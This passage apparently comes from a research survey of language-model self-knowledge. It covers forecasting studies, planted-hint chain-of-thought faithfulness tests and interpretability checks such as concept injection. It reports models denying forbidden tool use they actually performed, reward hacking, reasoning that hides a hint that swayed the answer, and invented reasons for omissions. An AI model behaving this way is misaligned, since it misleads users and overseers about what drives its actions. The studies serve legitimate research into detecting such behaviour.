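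A record of a model's past behaviour also didn't help that model more than it helped other models. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, though this may only be because Sonnet is a better reader. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had the six smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

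### How much there is to know

A model can show self-knowledge in this test only if its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of it does with

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

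For accuracy, $r_{\text{pool}}$ averages 0.83. Before any correction for noise, the other models therefore account for $0.83^2 \approx 0.69$ of the variation in a model's accuracy across subjects. The remaining 31% includes measurement noise as well as variation specific to the model. If the ceiling were 0.85, the model-specific share would be $1 - (0.83/0.85)^2 \approx 0.05$, close to the roughly 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar report.

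A share of 0.04 means that models find nearly the same subjects hard. Even a model that knew all its own peculiarities could hardly improve on a forecast for AI models in general, so a model's failure to improve on that forecast is weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

The airline agent's policy violations are at the other extreme, with a share of about 0.97. Models differ greatly in which requests lead them to break the rules, so self-knowledge could substantially improve their forecasts. Yet models' forecasts about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only +0.01 when based on a description and +0.11 when based on the exact items. This isn't strong evidence against self-knowledge, because there were only seven conditions per model and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation. They may have failed because they couldn't foresee how the customer would behave.

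The bias evaluation is a cleaner test because its share is about 0.76, it has 33 conditions, and each item contains everything the model needs for its decision. When the models were shown the items, the questions about "you" and about AI agents in general both scored +0.26. This is probably the most informative null result in the study, because there was a lot to know and the models could see all of it.

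The share is an upper limit, since a model may have stable quirks that it can't report. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour predicts, forecasts from the exact items still had a small correlation with the model's own behaviour (+0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20). They don't count this as self-knowledge, because a careful outside reader of the items might have picked up the same information.

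### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" does change the level of the forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description forecast a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were 7 points higher than for AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 2 points higher when they saw the items. Blandfort and Pawar analysed this shift only after seeing the final test results, so it carries less weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

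Over all nine evaluations, models' self-reports from a description were 19 points too low, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 7 points too low. On reward hacking, however, models predicted their own behaviour more accurately. They put their own rate only 2 points too low on average, while the rate they gave for AI agents in general was 31 points above their own measured behaviour.

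A model could produce this shift without concealing anything. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents in general invites an estimate of frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Forecasts also depend on how the behaviour is described. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the description specified that the behaviour meant picking the wrong answer for points, although the model's measured behaviour stayed the same.

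Models predicted their own behaviour better when asked which of two situations was more likely to make them act in some way than when asked to state a rate. The correlation was +0.22 for the comparison and +0.04 for plain self-report. So models have some usable information that doesn't show up when they flatly deny a behaviour, although the results for AI agents in general suggest that most of it is about AI assistants as a class.

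### Scale and fine-tuning

The frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models' on the four evaluations suited to comparing them. The difference in correlation was +0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Scale could still make a difference, because the interval includes an improvement of 0.15, which would matter a good deal when the starting correlation is near zero. Across the twelve entries, those with higher accuracy on the multiple-choice questions tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries the correlation of +0.48 could easily be due to chance.

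Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own yes-or-no answers to questions about many kinds of behaviour. The models then had to forecast how much a question's wording would tilt them towards "yes" for kinds of behaviour missing from the training data. All four models' forecasts improved. The correlation between Gemma 4 31B's forecasts and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

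But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, by about 5 percentage points on average for Gemma and 27 for Llama 3.3 70B. After training, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 72B correlated 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to predict how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, but they report that its forecasts correlated less with its old behaviour (0.74) than with its new behaviour (0.93). Llama's result is closer to that of Binder and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour and found that its forecasts changed to match.

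The improvement was also narrow. Fine-tuning Llama to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, raised its accuracy on that task from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its self-reports on the behavioural evaluations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Self-knowledge did not always account for all of the improvement in self-reports. Training on the yes-or-no records raised Llama's score on the bias evaluation by 0.22, but it also made Llama more typical, so the other models' average behaviour became a better predictor of Llama's, by 0.13.

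Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that fits self-simulation well. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, and training only has to connect that information to the forecast. No single prompt produces activations that contain how often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach that rate as a fact to memorise. They haven't tested this hypothesis on activations.

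### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, got a more favourable result from models with no special training. Their benchmark has four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a particular word near the start of its answer without writing the answer out. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 60.4%, and Hermes 4 405B scored 38.2%. In the second, a model predicts how it would divide its probability between two options in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In the third, it identifies which of several similar questions produced a given answer. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word from them.

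Naphade and colleagues also had models make these predictions about one another. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This result agrees with what Binder and colleagues found, but it seems to conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's finding of an advantage of only 0.02.

Much of the conflict between these results may come from the difference between predicting single answers and predicting rates. A model can predict its first few words by starting to compute them, but to predict whether it would abandon an answer, it must also predict a second turn of conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Blandfort and Pawar also showed their models individual items, some of which, such as the loan decisions, needed only one response.

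The controls differ too. Naphade and colleagues didn't adjust for similarity between models, so the objection to Binder and colleagues' comparison also applies here. They also didn't ask about AI models in general. In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer than its immediate answers to the probabilities it gave after reasoning. GPT-5.2 may have predicted its own conclusions, or it may only have predicted how careful reasoning usually changes a snap judgement. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking it to forecast another model's conclusions about the same dilemmas and checking which model the forecasts fit.

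Naphade and colleagues used a cleverer way to rule out general knowledge in a small training experiment. They trained Qwen3 8B to respond to 500 questions with words assigned at random from a list of 50. Afterwards it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" for those questions, although its training had included no questions of that kind. General knowledge can't explain the improvement, because the words were arbitrary. But the model was allowed to output only words from the list, so it may have produced the trained word because the prompt contained the original question, whatever else the prompt asked. Naphade and colleagues could have ruled this out by also asking it for another model's first word.

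Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, asked 16 models from eight labs to predict their own success on tasks that combine two subjects, such as arithmetic and logic. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right, so each overestimated itself by at least 19 percentage points. Overconfidence on this scale isn't universal. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of accuracy, models underestimated themselves by 8 points when given a description and overestimated themselves by 7 points when shown the questions. The gap in *MIRROR* may be larger because the combined tasks were harder than they looked.

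Wang's main measure, the compositional calibration error, is less convincing than these plain figures. It takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy on each combined task and subtracts the same gap for one of the two subjects alone. Scores run from 0.43 to 0.76 on the larger set of tasks, and Wang reads them as a universal failure. But if each task counts as either right or wrong, a model that succeeds half the time has an average gap of 0.5 whether its confidence is always 50% or always 90%. At 50% the gap is 0.5 every time, and at 90% it is 0.1 on the successes and 0.9 on the failures. The combined part of the measure therefore can't distinguish good calibration from overconfidence on such tasks, whereas the Brier score could.

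*MIRROR* also tests whether models act on information about their own weaknesses. Wang gave them two-part tasks and counted how often, in a model's weak subjects, it went ahead with a part and got it wrong. The rate was 60.0% without any help and 60.5% when the model saw its own scores. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%. It fell to 14.3% when outside software decided instead and passed weak-subject work to someone else, partly because work passed on can't count as the model's failure. The model would have got nearly 39% of the passed-on parts right.

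Blandfort and Pawar found that a record of past behaviour did improve forecasts, from +0.04 to +0.19. The two results are compatible, since a model may use its scores when forecasting but ignore them when choosing what to do. Both are evidence against fixing the problem by telling a model how it tends to behave.

Wang also reports that self-knowledge doesn't improve with size. The evidence is the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answer and its accuracy when it doesn't, which stayed flat across versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. That difference could stay flat even if larger models were better at forecasting their own success, so this finding adds little to Blandfort and Pawar's inconclusive result on scale.

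### What a correlation can say about fabrication

A correlation measures whether a model forecasts more misbehaviour where its true rate is higher, not how many of its statements are false. A model that forecasts 0%, 10% and 20% when the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60% has a perfect correlation, although every forecast is wrong by 40 points. A model that forecasts 0% everywhere scores zero, even if it misbehaves only once in a thousand attempts.

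This happened in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of forbidden tool use, where all twelve entries denied that they would ever use the forbidden tool. The denial was correct in every condition of the final test for both versions of GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. The other nine used the tool about 42% of the time on average. Those nine fabricated their denials, and GPT-5.5's denial, though true, may be no better supported, since every other model gave the same answer. The correlations don't reflect any of this. The nine score zero, and the three whose denials were true drop out of the calculation because their behaviour never varied.

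The average size of the errors is closer to what a user would want to know. Self-reports from a description missed the measured rate by an average of 25 percentage points. Forecasts about AI agents in general missed by 27, and using the other models' average behaviour as the prediction missed by 18. By this measure, self-reports were slightly better than the general forecasts, although they were worse at ranking the conditions.

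None of these figures measures how often a model would have admitted that it didn't know. When Blandfort and Pawar asked a model for a rate, they told it to reply with only a whole-number percentage, so a model that followed the instructions couldn't express doubt or abstain. A forecast of 0% may be badly wrong, but the model might have said it wasn't sure if the instructions had allowed it.

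## Experiments that test the reasons models give for their answers

A model that can't predict how often it will follow a hint might still be able to report, after following one, that the hint was the reason for its answer. Researchers can check such a report without looking inside the model if they supply the hint themselves.

### The planted-hint test

An evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the cue switches the model's answer to B, the evaluator checks whether the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its final answer) acknowledges the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which it does.

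Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Their cues cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the cues.

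Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions don't seem to be due to lack of space.

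### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. They come from nine families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 academic questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints.

One of the six hints reordered the options so that the target came first, which gave the models no text to acknowledge. The other five produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Two automatic classifiers then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The other classifier, a pipeline, counted any chain of thought containing a telltale phrase as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

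| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
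| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Sonnet as the grader, the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models acknowledged hints more often than the older ones, so training may matter more than size, though two pairs of models are weak evidence.

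Young suggests that models readily flag rule-breaking because they are trained to, and that admitting deference to an expert or to an earlier answer conflicts with their training to reason independently. The kind of cue also mattered in an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

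But some of the low rate for the earlier-conversation hint may come from noise. Reordering the options moved answers to the target in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how often an answer lands on a particular wrong option for little reason. If 186 of the switches under each hint were accidents too, they would make up 29% of the 650 cases for the earlier-conversation hint but only 9% of the cases for the professor hint. The model would be right not to credit the hint for those accidental switches. Young ran each question only once without a hint, whereas several runs would have shown which answers were already unstable.

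Models acknowledged hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. Young searched for words such as "professor" and "grader", and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, at 99.3% and 79.9%.

Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, not to explain their choice. A final answer that gives a letter and a sentence of argument leaves out nearly all the reasoning. Showing suppression would require evidence that final answers omit hints more often than other steps that mattered as much. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

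### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two classifiers' overall results on the same chains of thought differed by 13 percentage points. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a third classifier that only searched for telltale phrases gave 74.4%.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each classifier counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the pipeline found 883 acknowledgements that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet found only 2 that the pipeline missed. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out itself, then gives an argument for B. The pipeline would count this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet might not, because the text presents the argument as the reason for the answer. If the model had picked C without the hint, the professor's opinion was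 probably the reason it chose B, and its claim to have worked the problem out independently is misleading.

A person who monitors a model for outside influence may need only the mention, which is a warning that something could have swayed the answer. Someone who asks the model why it chose B needs Sonnet's stricter standard. But Sonnet is still judging the text, and it could be wrong about which sentences determined the answer.

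The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. These figures contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable across the two classifiers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, but in *Lie to Me* it scored 74.8% under Sonnet and 94.8% under the pipeline. Young's more explicit hints and a different version of the model may also account for part of the rise from 39%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as an acknowledgement.

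### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a reason false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach. A network spreads its computation over many numbers at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. They argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete, but the reasons it states can still be real.

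Zaman and Srivastava tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions that take several steps to answer. At least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the planted-hint test, for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then put those explanations through two other tests. The first replaces the chain of thought with three dots, and the original chain of thought counts as faithful if the answer changes. The second trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and the chain of thought counts as faithful if forgetting any single step changes the answer. In many settings more than 20% passed the first test, and for Llama 3.2 3B at least half of those eligible passed the second.

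These tests show whether the reasoning affected the answer, but not whether the model disclosed what shaped that reasoning. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to argue for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. Removing the argument would change the answer, so the explanation would pass the test. But the user still wouldn't know that the model argued for B because of the professor's remark.

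Their causal mediation analysis separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. They found that a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. This is good evidence that the reasoning influences the answer rather than being added after the answer is settled. But the same reply applies here, because a rationalisation that influences the answer would give the same result.

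Their other argument uses repeated sampling. If a model leaves the hint out because it has to be selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, then some of its other attempts at the same question should include it. They drew 128 samples per question. If $n$ of these switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those name the hint, the chance that $k$ explanations drawn from the $n$ include at least one that names it is

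$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint came from metadata or from black squares that marked an option, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava take the growth under the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, because they expect extra samples not to help a model that is unfaithful. But a model that names the hint even occasionally will show the same growth. If Gemma named the professor in 13% of its explanations for every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. A user normally reads one explanation, and 87% of those would leave the professor out. The curve shows that the model can mention the hint, which is useful to someone who can sample many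 times.

The objection does support a narrower conclusion, that the planted-hint test doesn't measure how often models invent reasons, because failing to mention a hint is an omission rather than a fabrication.

### When a model has to account for the omission

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of false and misleading output, makes the same distinction between invented reasons and omissions such as skipped steps or unstated assumptions. It also cites Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), who found that models invented reasons even when no cue had been planted. The models they tested leaned towards "yes" or "no" on certain questions and justified their answers with reasons that contradicted one another.

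Researchers can separate omission from fabrication by asking a model directly about the missing item. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three reasoning models had to list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein into the model's chain of thought. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They used 50 such lists, with 100 samples for each model and version.

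| Model | Extreme reason: item stayed in the list | Extreme reason: model disclosed it | Plausible reason: item stayed in the list | Plausible reason: model disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason, they often gave another, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. This is fabrication because nothing in the reasoning supports the claim.

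The most informative results are for Qwen3-235B, which dropped the item about equally often with both versions but disclosed the plausible reason four times as often as the extreme one. Lack of self-knowledge can't easily explain that difference, because the reason was in the model's own reasoning text, and some responses described that text accurately, so the model could have read it. How the reason would sound to the user seems to have affected whether the model reported it. In a separate case study with a list of presidents, the same kind of instruction was in the user's message, and DeepSeek-R1 readily attributed the omission of Abraham Lincoln to the user.

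The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. Hao and colleagues say the follow-up question was for lists that left the item out, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, which is the number of all lists with an inserted reason. A model can't correctly explain an omission it didn't make. If they did ask about every list, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% among the lists that really omitted the item. Its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to at most 7%.

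The non-disclosure rate of more than 90% for extreme reasons is also an upper limit on the fabrication rate, because it includes evasive answers. The scoring rubric has a separate category for these answers, which stay vague and commit to no particular cause. A model that said it didn't know why it had left Einstein out would presumably be scored as evasive, although that would be the right response to a question about itself if the answer wasn't available to it.

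Outright invention can be much less common in ordinary planted-cue tests. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models invented knowledge to support at most 15.2% of the cues they followed. A model that only answers a question can leave out the cue without saying anything false about it, whereas one that has to explain an omission must give a reason.

### Models that report what they weigh

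The experiments described so far test whether a model volunteers or admits an awkward influence on its answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe an ordinary influence when nothing discourages it. Their design is the forerunner of the one Atkinson and colleagues used to study grounding.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of purchase or choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. If $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on it, Macbeth prefers the option with the higher score:

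$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

A character with a weight of −60 on floor area and +80 on ceiling height would tend to want a small condo with high ceilings. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights.

The models then made new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. Reported and learned weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the same models without fine-tuning correlated with those learned weights at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

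A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a single report could still be far off. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to .74 and .75 for characters whose weights hadn't appeared in those examples. It also helped when the models chose for new characters using preferences they already had, raising the correlations from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. Some of that gain may come from learning to use the scale, since the examples showed how to express a dislike as a negative weight. The best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about .80, so people can do better than the stocking shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did.

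The result shows that a model can report its reasons faithfully, but not how it does so. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices without inspecting the process behind them when they report. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes the same point in distinguishing stored self-knowledge from real-time monitoring. The design also can't establish privileged access, because both models learned from the same choices, so a description of Macbeth's preferences that fits GPT-4o would largely fit GPT-4o mini too.

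Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that nobody had trained into the models on purpose. They asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all four. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

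To find out what mattered, they fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 training problems:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_{f} \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is how many levels A is ahead of B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is how strongly that attribute affects the model's choice. The attribute with the largest product $\beta_f d_f$ in favour of the predicted choice counts as the main driver. Suppose safety has a $\beta$ of 1.5 and durability 0.4, and A is one level safer and two levels more durable. Safety contributes 1.5 and durability 0.8, so safety is the main driver even though A's lead on durability is larger.

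The regression predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, and the attribute the model named matched the driver in 61.0% of cases. The second figure understates how accurately the models named their reasons, because when the regression predicts the wrong option, its driver favours an option the model rejected, and the model is unlikely to name that attribute. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those would be about 76%. Disagreement was also most common when two attributes contributed almost equally. It was 42.0% in the quarter of cases with the closest contributions and 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest driver.

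A removal test shows that the remaining disagreements weren't just regression errors. In 314 cases from three settings where the named attribute and the driver differed, removing the driver from the problem changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. So the regression usually picked the more influential attribute, but the named one often mattered too. In most of these reports, the models seem to have ranked real reasons incorrectly. They rarely invented reasons, judging by a version of the task that included an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a drug label's border. The models named that attribute in no more than 0.3% of cases.

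Freedman and Toni also had a fresh copy of each model score how decisive each attribute was, without choosing first. Its top attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the model that had just chosen. Making the choice seems to have given the model no extra information about it. The comparison is rough because the two methods asked for different kinds of answer, but it agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that questions about "you" bring little advantage.

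### Explanations that make predictions

An explanation can also imply what the model would do if the input were different. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models give their explanations as edited texts. A model first classified a film review as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. It then edited the text as little as possible to try to change its own answer, and finally classified the edited version. The edited text counted as a faithful explanation if the model's answer changed.

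Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, larger models succeeded much more often. Size and flip rate correlated at 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In the planted-hint results, by contrast, size made little difference. This is probably because the editing task depends heavily on general competence. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a review would flip the verdict of almost any good classifier, so a model can succeed without knowing anything about itself in particular. Kalyvas and colleagues could have tested this by asking one model to edit texts to flip another model's verdict.

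Their comparison of prompts is more relevant to self-knowledge. In one condition, the model had to identify the key reasons for its verdict before editing those parts of the text. With this step, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they flipped the verdict less often. Asking for reasons thus made the explanations look better to human readers but less accurate about the model.

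In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people and judge models a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question. They predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it. For instance, one original question asks whether all birds fly, and the altered version asks whether some do.

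Explanations raised the weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, averaged over types of alteration. The gains were almost the same whether the explained model had written its reasoning before the answer or a justification afterwards. Judges could also decide that they couldn't infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from their making more guesses.

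Among 28 human participants, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference that small could easily be chance. Participants also saw the explanation on their second look at each problem, and the second look may have helped by itself. Unlike *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the study doesn't compare a model's own explanations with another model's. An explanation that mentions the National School Lunch Program, one of the study's examples, could help a reader predict how any well-informed model would answer a question about school lunches.

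The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

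## Checking self-reports against the model's internal states

Planting a hint can show that the hint changed a model's answer, but not the steps in between. Researchers with access to the model's activations can compare the model's account with those steps, or with an internal state they planted themselves.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models, correctly adds 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but its internal computation had used a different method.

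Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how researchers identify a model's internal steps. They look for features, patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, and trace which features influence which others. To check a trace, they change a feature and see whether the answer changes as expected. For example, when Claude is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, replacing its "Texas" features with "California" ones changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

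For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1 or adds the tens column. One part of Claude's account loosely matches what the network did, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the final 5.

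This is probably the clearest case of a model fabricating an account of its own mechanism. The researchers learned the real steps from the activations, not from anything the model wrote. Claude described specific steps and expressed no doubt about them. It also had no apparent reason to hide the truth, unlike the models that had to explain why they left Einstein off a list. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them.

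The same model does decline some questions about the world, such as which sport Michael Batkin plays. Declining is its default, and only features for familiar names or topics, such as "Michael Jordan", switch that default off. Sometimes a name is familiar enough to activate those features even though the model has no other information about the person, and it then makes up an answer. A question about adding two numbers contains nothing unfamiliar, which may be why Claude didn't decline that one either. This is speculation, because it extends a finding about names to a question that has none.

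A single sum can't show how often Claude misdescribes its arithmetic or its other processes, or whether newer models do the same. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artefact of the tools. Other models also seem to add in ways that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it. If those models also claimed to carry the 1, they would probably be wrong too, but the finding is about how they add, not how they describe it.

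Claude's accounts of its calculations are sometimes accurate. When it had to work out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched its activations, which included features for the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

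### Concept injection

Understanding a trace takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Concept injection avoids this work because the researcher creates the internal state and so already knows what a true report would be. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used it on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

To find the direction for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer of the network, $v$ for the concept's direction and $\alpha$ for the strength of the injection, the altered activations are

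$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the network. It then had to report whether it noticed one and, if so, what it was about.

Lindsey set four criteria for a report to count as introspective.

| Criterion | What the report must do | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Describe the internal state correctly | Claude's claim to have carried the 1 |
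| Grounding | Depend on the state, so that a different state would produce a different report | A model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to |
| Internality | Draw on the state inside the network, not on text the model has already written | A model rereads its own sentences and infers that it is fixated on a topic |
| Metacognitive representation | Come from an internal recognition of the state, not just an urge to say a word | An injected "love" makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love" |

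Injection tests the first three criteria well. The text stays the same, so a correct report has to depend on the altered activations. A detection counted only if the model reported it before mentioning the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion. The evidence for it is that an urge to say "dust" wouldn't by itself make a model answer that it notices something unusual.

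Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, detecting and correctly naming about 20% of injected concepts. The test used 50 concepts, so if each got one trial, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The 20% also comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported one, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Even so, a model that was guessing would hardly ever name the right concept.

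Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim to detect something because that lets it talk about the concept. When Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

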